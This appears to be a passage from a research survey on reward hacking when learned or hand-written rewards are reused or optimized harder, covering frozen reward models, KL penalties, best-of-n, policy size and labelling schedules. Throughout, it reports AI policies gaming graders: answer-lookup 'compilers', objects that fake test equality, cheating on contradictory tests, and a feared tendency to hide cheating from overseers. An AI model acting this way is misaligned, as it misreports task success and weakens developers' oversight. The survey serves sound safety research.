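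The trend did not appear in a simpler task either, where an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid from one corner to another. Relearners there did slightly better than their samplers, and giving the sampler more practice did not significantly reduce their performance. After about 400,000 steps the learned reward drifted further from the true one, according to a distance measure that ignores scale and some other differences that can't affect the best policy, but this had no visible effect on the relearners' performance. McKinney and colleagues think the problem is unlikely to arise in a small grid. Either the sampler finds the best policy for the learned reward in every round, so a relearner can only match it, or the sampler explores too little and the whole process fails.

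### Frozen rewards in Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had already tested learned rewards on new agents in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They first trained agents on nine games using an expert's demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of clips. In most runs, a script that knew the game score supplied the preferences. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

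A new agent trained with a finished reward model did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, although it should have learned more easily because it didn't have to wait for the reward model to improve. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

The original agents could stumble on similar loopholes, but while labelling continued, the labeller could mark down a trick once an agent used it often enough for it to appear in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops of this kind during online labelling, and found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen.

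In their experiment, labels on the current policy controlled that policy's exploits but did not produce a reward model that was safe for a new agent, even one no more capable than the old agent. However, the new agents not only started afresh but also trained without further labels. Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization against a frozen reward model without changing the agent, so the missing labels may account for much of the damage. The published curves show only one run per game.

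### Lost, or exploiting?

A relearner can earn little true reward for two reasons. It may find behaviour that the reward model overrates, so its learned score is high. Or the reward model's scores may give a beginner nothing useful to follow, so the relearner never learns to score well even on the reward model. In the regret formula, the first failure is overoptimization, and the second makes the middle bracket positive.

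The second failure should become less serious as policies improve, because a policy that already behaves competently needs less guidance through the beginner's stage. But a better optimizer finds more of the behaviour that the reward model overrates, so the first failure should become more serious.

The failures in Atari and on the divided grid are clearly exploitation. In Atari, the predicted reward rose as the game score fell. The HalfCheetah failures are less clear, because McKinney and colleagues compare the relearners by true reward and attribute the failures to poor guidance for a randomly initialized policy. Their most cited trend may therefore mostly reflect policies getting lost, which would make it weak evidence that concentrated labels invite hacking by stronger policies. They are uncertain whether the same phenomenon causes the failures in HalfCheetah and Atari.

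A better test would restart the policy and, separately, train it for longer than the original. A study of repaired reward functions did roughly this.

### Repairing a reward where the policy exploits it

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a paper they have since revised, begin with a reward that a person has written by hand. Such rewards often fail in one particular place. For example, a reward for high average traffic speed leads self-driving cars to block a motorway's on-ramp, since the traffic already on the motorway then moves faster. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the hand-written reward and learns a correction g to add to it:

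learned reward = hand-written reward + g

Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Compare complete runs of that policy with runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers.
3. Refit g to all the comparisons so far, and start again.

The fit uses the ordinary preference loss with two penalties. If the hand-written reward ranks a pair of runs correctly, the first penalty keeps the correction g close to zero on both. If it ranks them wrongly, the second keeps g close to zero on the better run, so g mostly lowers the worse run's score. Both penalties weaken over the rounds, in case the hand-written reward is wrong in other ways.

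This method is decision-focused because every comparison includes the current policy's behaviour. It differs from ordinary on-policy labelling in two ways that matter for new policies. First, unlabelled behaviour keeps its hand-written score plus any correction the network extrapolates, so less of the reward depends on extrapolation. Second, each comparison pairs the current policy with a different one. In the three-response example, if a policy always gave the damaging response C, only a comparison with another response could reveal the problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried replacing half the comparisons with pairs of runs from the current policy. Learning generally became less efficient and less stable, though the mixture eventually did better in a pandemic-control task.

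They then trained new policies, with new random seeds, on the finished rewards for three tasks: motorway traffic, lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, and insulin doses for a simulated diabetic patient. The new policies came close to optimal in all three, so a restart alone did no harm, unlike in HalfCheetah and some of the Atari games.

When new policies trained for more steps than the policies had during the repair, performance held steady in traffic and improved in the pandemic task. In the glucose task, where the hand-written reward put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health, performance deteriorated once training had gone on for substantially longer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training any new policy for about as many steps as the policies had during the repair, which amounts to advising against training a stronger policy on the finished reward.

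A theorem in the paper helps explain why the number of steps matters. It assumes, among other things, that the comparisons are noise-free and cover everything both policies do, and that the policy is optimal for the current reward. Under these assumptions, if a round leaves the policy unchanged, the policy must be at least as good as the reference policy. But a real policy is never quite optimal for its reward. So the repair can appear to settle because the policy has stopped finding new exploits, and more training may then find one.

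The glucose result is the most direct evidence so far that longer training can make a policy strong enough to break a reward that had worked. It comes from one of three tasks, with three seeds per task. The curves track only the true reward, so they don't rule out instability in the training algorithm itself. The test didn't include a broadly labelled reward, so although the result bears on whether focused labels leave exploitable errors, it can't show whether broader labels would have prevented them.

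### A parallel from planning

A policy can become stronger through more training or more search, and MuZero makes it possible to study search separately. MuZero is a DeepMind system that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. It chooses moves by searching ahead in a learned model of the game. That model is decision-focused in much the same sense as before, since it is trained to predict rewards, values and likely moves, but not what the screen or board will look like.

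He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurately such a model evaluates behaviour that its own policy wouldn't choose. They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. They compared the total reward that each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total that the sequence earned. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. On the first two tasks, models from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the policies that the same agents would have later. A reward model is in the same situation when its policy has improved since the model was trained.

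MuZero normally guides its search with a policy prior, a network that predicts which moves the agent tends to choose. At each step the search follows the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value so far, π(a) is its probability under the prior, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries and c is a slowly changing factor. Take two untried actions with prior probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001. The second gets a bonus 500 times smaller, so the search will seldom look at it, and it will seldom run into the model's mistakes about it.

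To see what the prior contributes, He and colleagues replaced it with one that treats all actions alike. They also replaced MuZero's value network with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. Unguided search had some success on the pole task but did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. It failed completely on the other two tasks. On the pole task, they confirmed that guided search stayed on paths where the model's predictions were more accurate.

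The prior works much like the KL penalty in RLHF, which also discourages moves away from familiar behaviour. Like the penalty, it also limits improvement. Guided search improved on the prior's choices in the first two tasks, but by much less than with a perfect model, and it did not improve on them in Breakout.

The parallel is limited because MuZero's model predicts what actions will lead to, and during training the game supplies real rewards for whatever the agent tries. A bad plan therefore produces data that can correct it, much as in Ross and Bagnell's method. The experiment by He and colleagues removed this correction by testing saved models, which makes it comparable to testing a frozen reward model. But it measured the size of the errors and not their direction, so the failed searches show that the errors were harmful, but not that overestimates did all the harm.

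MuZero's results are also evidence for decision-focused training. Its model was reliable only near the current policy, but that was enough for superhuman play as long as the search stayed close to that policy and fresh data kept arriving.

### Do language models start from scratch?

The robots and game agents in the relearning experiments mostly began with random behaviour, whereas a second language model run with the same reward model usually starts from the same fine-tuned model as the first. Such a run never produces random text, so a reward model that can't guide a policy starting from random behaviour may do no harm.

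The starting point also affects which false scores a policy can find. Shang and colleagues derive how training changes a response's logit, the number that the policy converts into a probability. If responses share no features, the logit grows at a rate of

(the response's current probability) × (its score minus the policy's average score)

A badly overrated response therefore becomes more common only slowly while it is rare. Suppose one policy gives such a response once in ten tries and another gives it once in 100,000. If nothing else differs, the second policy will take roughly 10,000 times as long to shift toward it. A fine-tuned language model gives most kinds of nonsense a tiny probability, while an untrained robot tries many strange movements from the beginning. A language model would therefore almost never find some of the exploits that relearners find.

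This is a good reason not to treat relearning failures as predictions about language models, but the protection is limited and weakens with longer training. When responses share features, training on common responses can also raise the probability of rare ones that resemble them. The protection also covers only exploits that are improbable at the start. A long, confident and wrong answer isn't improbable for a language model, and the divided grid shows that a sufficiently good optimizer can find a false score without starting from random behaviour.

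Developers also reuse reward models on policies other than the original one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that they can choose a publicly available reward model instead of training their own. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, tested such reuse by training the same fine-tuned language model, Tulu 3 8B, with PPO against each of 17 frozen reward models. Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Every reasonably accurate reward model that was built from Tulu's model family and trained on similar prompts raised that average to around 60. Accuracy beyond a moderate level made little difference.

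Results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. The change of family hurt results most, and some of the benchmark's top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. Even a small mismatch could hurt. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the unsuitable starting points, comes from the same base model as Tulu and differs only in its later training.

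This looks like a relearning failure in language models, but it is probably not exploitation. The researchers reported each run's best checkpoint, so a policy that improved and then overoptimized would still have been scored at its peak. Low scores at the best checkpoint suggest that the reward model guided the policy poorly from early on. Reward model accuracy did predict results well when the policy wrote 16 answers and the reward model picked one, which doesn't move the policy away from the answers it already gives.

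Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) repeatedly updated a reward model on the outputs of one policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then used it to train a policy from a different family, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The new policy scored up to 4.8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with the updated versions than with the original reward model. In this case, focusing on one policy's outputs made the reward model better for another policy, which agrees with the SAVE result.

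However, the training in that test was mild. The Mistral policy had a single round of direct preference optimization, with no process of scoring new responses with the reward model and reinforcing the best ones, so there was little opportunity to find responses that the reward model overrated.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy specifically to find a reward model's weaknesses. The policy earns more for responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. This disagreement makes it more likely that the response is bad and the high score is wrong. An ordinary policy has no second reward model to direct it towards such responses, so it would have to come across them while being trained to score highly on the first.

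## Do stronger policies exploit learned rewards more?

A policy can become better at finding high scores in several ways. It can train for more steps or with a weaker KL penalty, so that it ends up further from its starting point. It can be a larger network. Without further training, it can write many answers and submit the one with the highest score. Or it can learn something new, such as how to tamper with the code that grades it. Developers often make all of these changes at once, but they don't all have the same effect on reward hacking.

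The experiments also differ in whether researchers trained the policies against a flawed reward. Some did, which gave the policies a chance to learn an exploit. Others only tested finished models for cheating, and those models' behavior comes from earlier training on rewards that outsiders rarely know.

### Weakening the KL penalty

The three-response example shows how suddenly a penalty can stop protecting a policy. Suppose the starting policy gives the damaging response C once in 1,000 times and otherwise gives A and B equally often. The focused reward model scores A at 1.0, B at 0.6 and C at 2.0. As before, the optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(score/τ), where τ is the KL coefficient. With τ = 1, the products are:

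- A: 0.4995 × e¹ = 1.358
- B: 0.4995 × e^0.6 = 0.910
- C: 0.001 × e² = 0.0074

The total is 2.275, so C's probability is 0.0074 / 2.275, or about 0.3 percent. With τ = 0.1, every exponent is ten times larger:

- A: 0.4995 × e¹⁰ ≈ 11,002
- B: 0.4995 × e⁶ ≈ 202
- C: 0.001 × e²⁰ ≈ 485,165

C now has 485,165 / 496,369, or about 98 percent, of the total. The policy's average true reward is 0.022 × 1 + 0.0004 × 0.6 + 0.977 × (−5), or about −4.86. The same steps give the other rows of this table. The last column uses the broad model's scores of 0.7, 0.8 and −4.7.

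| KL coefficient | Probability of C (focused model) | Learned reward (focused model) | True reward (focused model) | True reward (broad model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.98 | −4.86 | 0.71 |

Under a strong penalty, the focused model trains the better policy. Under a weak penalty, the policy trained on the focused model performs disastrously, while the one trained on the broad model loses only a little performance. The learned reward increases with every row of the table, so it can't be used to detect these losses.

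C becomes more likely than A once τ falls below 1/ln(499.5), which is about 0.16. Making C a hundred times rarer lowers that threshold only to about 0.09, so rarity offers little protection. The size of the overestimate matters much more. If the focused model had scored C at 1.1 instead of 2.0, τ would have to fall to 0.016 before C became more likely than A.

Weakening the penalty doesn't always do harm, as the top rows suggest. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online direct preference optimization to train a 4-billion-parameter policy to write stories. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, and a frozen language model judged which was better. A larger gold judge then rated the results on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The best gold rating rose from under 400 to over 1,100 as the researchers cut the penalty to a fiftieth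 of its original strength. They found no point at which a weaker penalty began to hurt, though one may lie beyond the range they tested.

### How long a policy takes to find a rare exploit

The formula gives the end point of training but not the time it takes to get there. A policy can learn to give C only after it has given C and received a high score for it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with a language model judging the answers. Such judges sometimes accept a lone opening bracket, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. For each loophole, the researchers calculated what they call its exposure:

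exposure = responses per training step × probability that the policy produces the loophole × probability that the judge accepts it

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. The policy produced exploits too rarely on its own for exploitation to take hold, so the researchers planted 14 loopholes in its fine-tuning data at different frequencies. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the loophole with the highest exposure. The loophole that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of them. No loophole with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of these runs.

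The runs used 256 responses per step. If C appears once in 1,000 responses and always earns a reward, its exposure is about 0.26 rewarded responses per step, far below that level. The loopholes that took hold did so only after 234 to 804 rewarded responses. Reaching even 234 would take C about 900 steps at that rate, although the rate would rise as training reinforced C. A team that stopped after 300 steps might never notice C and could conclude that its focused reward model was safe.

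Longer training can also lead a policy to exploit loopholes that looked unimportant at the start. In three of six further runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second loophole had replaced the first by step 300, although its initial exposure was only between 0.89 and 1.46. The judge accepted the second loophole more often, which gave it an advantage once nearly every response was an exploit.

Cheating depends on more than the number of training steps. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on coding problems with loopholes in the grading, using policies with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. It records the first step at which at least half of the responses cheated. A policy that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. Policies reached it sooner when more responses were sampled per problem or when the problems were ordered from easy to hard. With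 a better ordering of the same problems, training could run nearly twice as long before cheating became dominant.

### More search by an unchanged policy

Best-of-n sampling makes a policy stronger without any training. In the three-response example, the focused model picks C whenever C appears among the n responses, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With six responses, C appears 0.6 percent of the time, and there is almost always at least one A. The policy's average true reward is 0.96, higher than with any penalty in the table. With 100 responses, C appears 9.5 percent of the time and the average falls to 0.43. With 1,000, C appears 63 percent of the time and the average is −2.79.

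Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the same rise and fall can occur more generally. They also observed it on school mathematics problems with a public reward model, where accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern. Neither result required changing the policy.

Huang and colleagues also show that no amount of search can fully make up for reward errors. For any way of choosing among a policy's responses, there are cases in which the regret is at least

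¼ · √(C\* · ε²)

Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's own responses. C\* measures coverage as the ratio of a response's probability under the comparator to its probability under the policy, averaged over the comparator's responses. If the comparator always gives a response that the policy gives 1 percent of the time, C\* is 100. With a mean squared error of 0.0016, regret can then be at least 0.1 however many responses the policy writes. Labeling the policy's own responses helps by reducing ε², but C\* multiplies the remaining error and grows as the comparator's responses become rarer under the policy.

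It is hard to say whether search or training puts more pressure on a reward model. Search by best-of-n sampling moves the policy by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 responses. Gao and colleagues found that training with reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same improvement. When they compared the two methods at equal learned scores, the gold scores looked much more alike. They advise against using KL divergence to compare the strength of different methods.

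Coding agents search by revising a program until it passes the tests they can see. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. The researchers tested finished models without training them further. More rounds of revision did not close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in the worst cases the gap often widened. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

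### Larger policies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave early evidence that larger policies exploit rewards more. They trained policies on nine flawed, hand-written rewards, with the largest networks 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The true reward fell as capability increased in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed, for example, only the larger networks learned to block the motorway's on-ramp. Letting a policy control acceleration more finely also lowered the true reward.

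Greater skill helped in one of their other tasks. In the game Riverraid, policies were rewarded for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which raised their scores. A flawed reward can therefore do little damage if earning it takes the same skill as the real task.

For learned rewards, Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. The gold scores of both sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy improved less because it started out better. The researchers had expected it to overoptimize sooner. They suggest that training mainly reweights what the starting policy already does, so a larger policy is a better starting point but doesn't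 optimize the learned reward more strongly.

In more recent results, whether stronger policies exploit the reward more depends on the reward model. Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing policies of four sizes against frozen 4-billion-parameter judges. One judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing a story, and another gave only its answer. The reasoning judge had agreed with the gold judge more often on pairs of human-written stories. But during about 460 steps of training against the reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold rating peaked near step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end. With the answer-only judge, larger policies earned higher gold ratings.

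The choice of judge also mattered more for larger policies. The smallest policy did slightly better with the reasoning judge, but the largest did better with the answer-only judge, by 302 points at its peak. On the usual Elo scale, that lead corresponds to winning about 85 percent of comparisons.

This fits the idea that larger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues stress that their data do not show the mechanism. The gold judge was also an answer-only model from the same family, so it may share the answer-only judges' preferences. When a different model compared stories from policies trained with each kind of judge, it preferred those from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, or about half. With one answer-only judge, 94 percent of the policy's best-rated stories began with the same line, so a high gold rating can hide an obvious fault.

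Two other studies of trained policies reached opposite conclusions about how model size affects cheating. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) rewarded coding models for passing tests with known loopholes. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, but used a simple automated reward that strongly favored refusing. The table shows how often the trained policies cheated, by number of parameters.

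| | 1.5–2 billion | 4 billion | 7–8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding with exploitable tests (Beigi and colleagues) | 8% | – | 48% | 65% | – |
| Image questions with a reward that favored refusal (Yao and colleagues) | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | – | 18.3% |

The difficulty of the exploit may explain the difference. Any model can refuse to answer, so a larger model has no advantage in finding that exploit, and it is more likely to have a good answer instead. The coding exploits take some skill. One was to return an object that the programming language treats as equal to whatever the test expects, which a very small model may rarely write. This is a guess, because neither study varied the difficulty of the exploit separately.

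Even in the image task, size did not eliminate reward hacking. A separate judge rated 54.9 percent of the 32-billion-parameter policy's answers as worse than those of the same model before reinforcement learning. The effect of size also depended on the training algorithm. Yao and colleagues ran a harsher test that rewarded the policy for one exact refusal phrase. With DAPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2 percent at 2 billion parameters to 45.5 percent at 8 billion, but with RLOO it stayed at 67 or 68 percent.

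Among the studies that varied policy size, only Gao et al. and Raychev et al. used a reward learned from preferences. The others used hand-written rules, software tests or a language model following written instructions. These studies are evidence about how policies of different sizes respond to a flawed reward. But none compares a reward model trained mainly on the policy's outputs with one trained on broader labels, so they don't show whether the narrower training produces more of the flaws that large policies find.

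### Getting better and cheating more

A larger policy can be more useful and also exploit its reward more. A policy's true reward is its learned reward minus the amount by which the reward model overrates it. If a larger policy raises the learned reward by five points and the overrating by three, its true reward still goes up by two.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. The researchers trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge for this purpose, checked each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models judged the same answers, but their judgments were not used in training. Among the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, the researchers counted those that all three stronger models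 rejected.

The rejected share began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points over training at every policy size. All three policies ended with similar scores from the weak judge, but larger policies earned higher scores from the stronger judges, so the weak judge overrated the largest policy the least. The effect of policy size on exploitation therefore depends on the measure. The share of new credits that were false was about the same at each size, while total overrating fell as size increased.

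The timing also differed from that in the story-writing experiment. The stronger judges' score peaked at step 250 for the smallest policy, step 200 for the middle one and step 400 for the largest, whose training ended there. However, Mahmoud and colleagues ran each size only once.

Honest ability can weaken the pull of an exploit. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation took hold only on problems that the policy found hard. Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight answers to a problem and reinforces each according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the eight, the advantage of an accepted answer is

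√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

An exploit has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight answers that the judge accepts, but only about 0.5 if it is one of six accepted. A stronger policy solves more problems honestly, so it gains less from an exploit on those problems. But the incentive returns if a developer gives that policy harder problems.

*SpecBench* found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores for models with better general knowledge, though even the smallest gaps were above zero. Zhao and colleagues count every gap as reward hacking, but a model that tries to make the features work together and lacks the skill produces the same gap as one that games the visible tests. Part of the trend may therefore reflect better programming rather than less cheating.

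### Skills that outlast the reward

Network size may matter less than what a policy has learned to do. Beigi and colleagues regularly questioned a 14-billion-parameter coding model about the same code examples throughout its training. It could tell whether a solution was correct from around step 27, predict whether the flawed tests would accept it from around step 47, and explain how an exploit would work from around step 103. It began cheating often only around step 164. By the end of training, it passed most of the flawed tests, but its score on a complete set of tests had fallen from a peak of 49 percent to 12 percent.

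The researchers then switched copies of the model to different rewards. With a reward based on the complete tests, cheating dropped from 40 percent to 3 percent. But when they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, frequent cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time, so the model still knew how to cheat. For other copies, they closed two of the three loopholes, and the model switched to the third.

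Correcting a reward can therefore stop one exploit without making the policy less able to find the next. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, exploits have higher exposure from the start because a policy with these skills produces them more often. This matters when a frozen reward model is used to train a new policy that has already learned to exploit other graders. However, the coding experiment used software tests, and a preference-based reward model may not have equally clear rules for a policy to learn.

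Finished models vary widely in how often they cheat. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass them only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated in 54 percent of attempts on one set of tasks. But newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than an older one. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that on similar tasks GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 percent of attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in a combined 240 attempts.

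A model that rarely cheats in one setting gives only weak evidence that it will rarely cheat in another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that how often a model exploited one kind of loophole did not predict how often it exploited others. Some models won often and cheated little.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that comparisons between stronger and weaker models can't isolate the effect of ability, because their training also differs. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) provides a closer comparison, using tasks that involve software tools. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 percent of the tasks and exploited no loopholes.

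## Can labels keep up with the policy?

Most of the policies in those experiments were trained against a reward that nobody was correcting. A team that keeps labelling may do better. When the policy starts to exploit an error, some of the exploits appear in the next batch of labelled outputs, people mark them down, and the refitted reward model stops rewarding them. If this always happens in time, a focused reward model's errors about behaviour the policy has never tried don't matter, because people will label that behaviour once the policy tries it.

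### How much harm can a fragile reward model do?

Two safety researchers argued over this premise in 2023, in the comments on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by the research organisation FAR AI. The post points out that many plans for making AI safe use one AI system to help train another. In RLHF, the helper is the reward model. Even superhuman game-playing systems have proved vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them, so the post predicts that the helper will be exploitable too, and that the system in training will exploit it.

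In the discussion under the post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that online RLHF only needs a reward model that is right on average about what the current policy does, not one that resists every attack. People can keep it right by supplying new labels often enough. Each batch lets the policy optimize a little further before the scores become unreliable. On this view, a fragile reward model means training needs more labels, but larger models seemed to need fewer.

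Adam Gleave of FAR AI agreed that enough rounds would probably produce an accurate reward model but doubted that anyone could afford them. The number of corrections needed depends on how far each one generalizes. Suppose each exploit combines some of 20 tricks. If marking down one exploit trains the reward model to penalize a trick it uses wherever that trick appears, about 20 corrections are enough. If every combination needs its own correction, it takes about a million (2²⁰). Gleave feared something like the second case, because training models on attacks makes them more robust but still leaves them vulnerable to new ones.

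Greenblatt thought that collecting human data online made hacking easy to avoid. Gleave expected developers to collect such data, but not fast enough or in large enough amounts. The shortage would be worst when training teaches a new, superhuman skill rather than just bringing out abilities the language model already has. Teaching such a skill would take many more training steps, and human judgements for all of them would cost too much.

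They also disagreed about the effects an exploit has after people catch it. Greenblatt expected a hacked reward model to make the system less useful but not dangerous. Gleave worried mainly that rewarding bad behaviour for a time could give the policy a tendency to work against its developers, and that later corrections might teach it to fool them better.

The experiments partly support both Greenblatt and Gleave. Correcting the reward nearly ended cheating in Beigi and colleagues' coding model, as Greenblatt would predict. But the model kept the ability to cheat, and some of Wolf and colleagues' overoptimized policies never recovered. Gleave most feared that a policy would learn to hide its cheating from the people who correct it, and neither experiment shows this happening.

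To avoid lasting harm, Gleave suggested that developers train the policy, collect feedback on its outputs, then return the policy to its last checkpoint and repeat the training with the corrected reward model. They could do this several times, until people approved of the result. The policy they kept would never have earned a reward for an exploit that people caught. According to the post, if the earlier and later reward models lead to noticeably different policies, the difference may also reveal an exploit. This method requires extra training at every checkpoint, and it doesn't remove exploits that people miss.

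In a later exchange, Gleave accepted that in plain iterated RLHF the problem is mostly the number of labels needed. At worst the policy would move from one exploit to the next without becoming useful, which Gleave thought was probably not very dangerous.

### Labelling every 100 steps or every 200

Suppose an exploit makes up 1 in 10,000 of the policy's outputs and people label 2,000 outputs. The probability that none of the labeled outputs contains the exploit is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. Suppose also that the reward model overrates the exploit, so that its odds (the number of exploits divided by the number of other outputs) double every ten training steps. Exploits make up half of the outputs when the odds have grown from 1/9,999 to 1. This takes log₂(9,999) ≈ 13.3 doublings, or about 133 steps.

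One team labels another 2,000 outputs after 100 steps. A second team waits until step 200.

| | Next labels at step 100 | Next labels at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits as a share of outputs | 9.3% | 99.1% |
| Expected exploits among 2,000 labelled outputs | 186 | 1,981 |
| Expected pairs, out of 1,000, that compare an exploit with something else | 169 | 19 |
| Exploits produced so far, in full steps of output | 1.4 | 67 |

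Both teams find the exploit, but the first finds it while nine in ten outputs are still honest, so training has plenty of good behaviour to reinforce once the reward model is corrected. By the time the second team finds it, almost every output uses the exploit. That team's 19 mixed pairs may be enough to correct the reward model, but the policy rarely produces honest outputs, which Wolf and colleagues blamed for failed recoveries. By labelling twice as often, the first team cut the number of exploits by a factor of nearly 50.

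A batch of 2,000 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one exploit once exploits reach 0.15 percent of outputs, at about step 39. For about 94 steps after that, a batch would probably include the exploit while it still makes up less than half of outputs. If the reward model needs about ten examples to learn from, this window shrinks to about 76 steps. The 100-step schedule worked here partly by luck, since an exploit that began spreading at another point in the cycle could have gone from too rare to detect reliably to a majority of outputs between two batches.

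Making each batch of labels ten times larger would open the window only 33 steps earlier, because the exploit grows tenfold in that time. With the same total number of labels, a team could instead label ten times as often.

A stronger policy shortens the window. If it doubles the odds every five steps, the window lasts only 47 steps, and the team that labels at step 100 finds exploits in 99.1 percent of outputs, the same share the slower team found before. A labeling schedule that was safe for one policy may therefore be too slow for the next, even if the reward model has the same error.

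Steady doubling is an assumption, and there would be less warning under Shang and colleagues' formula, in which a rare response spreads slowly at first and then very fast. With steady doubling, the exploit stays below 1 percent of outputs for about half of the 133 steps. Under the formula, it would stay below 1 percent for about 99 percent of the time it takes to reach half of the outputs. The whole process might take much longer, but a series of clean batches would be weak evidence that the next one would be clean.

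The example also has only one exploit. If exploits appear one after another and each takes a round of 100 steps and 2,000 labels, then 20 of them take 2,000 steps and 40,000 labels, which is affordable. A million would take 100 million steps and 2 billion labels. Most of Greenblatt and Gleave's disagreement about cost is about which of these is closer to the truth. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of relabelling, which is too few to settle it.

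### When a late correction is good enough

Slow labels matter less if the mistakes made in the meantime do little harm. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* develops this idea. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. In such a situation, the system may behave badly for a while when it meets a new kind of input, but retraining on the new data changes its behaviour before anything irreversible happens, so nobody needs to anticipate the difficult cases.

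Christiano states the goal formally. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most that a single decision can cost, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before new data can affect the system. Compared with an aligned system, the total loss should be at most a constant times

ρ · k · √T

For a million decisions, each with a loss of at most 1 unit, and a delay of 100 decisions, the bound on total loss is 100,000 units (ignoring the constant), a tenth of the worst possible loss. With a delay of 1,000 decisions, the bound equals the worst possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. Because the bound grows with √T, where T is the number of decisions, the bound on average loss per decision shrinks as retraining continues.

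The formula comes from comparing each actual decision with the aligned one, assuming in both cases that the system behaves well from the next decision on. These differences add up exactly to the total loss. If the training objective is convex (roughly, it has no local minimum worse than the global one) and the aligned system used for comparison stays fixed, a standard result about gradient descent limits the sum to the order of √T. For neural networks, whose objectives aren't convex, Christiano argues informally that gradient descent should do about as well as the best model it can find.

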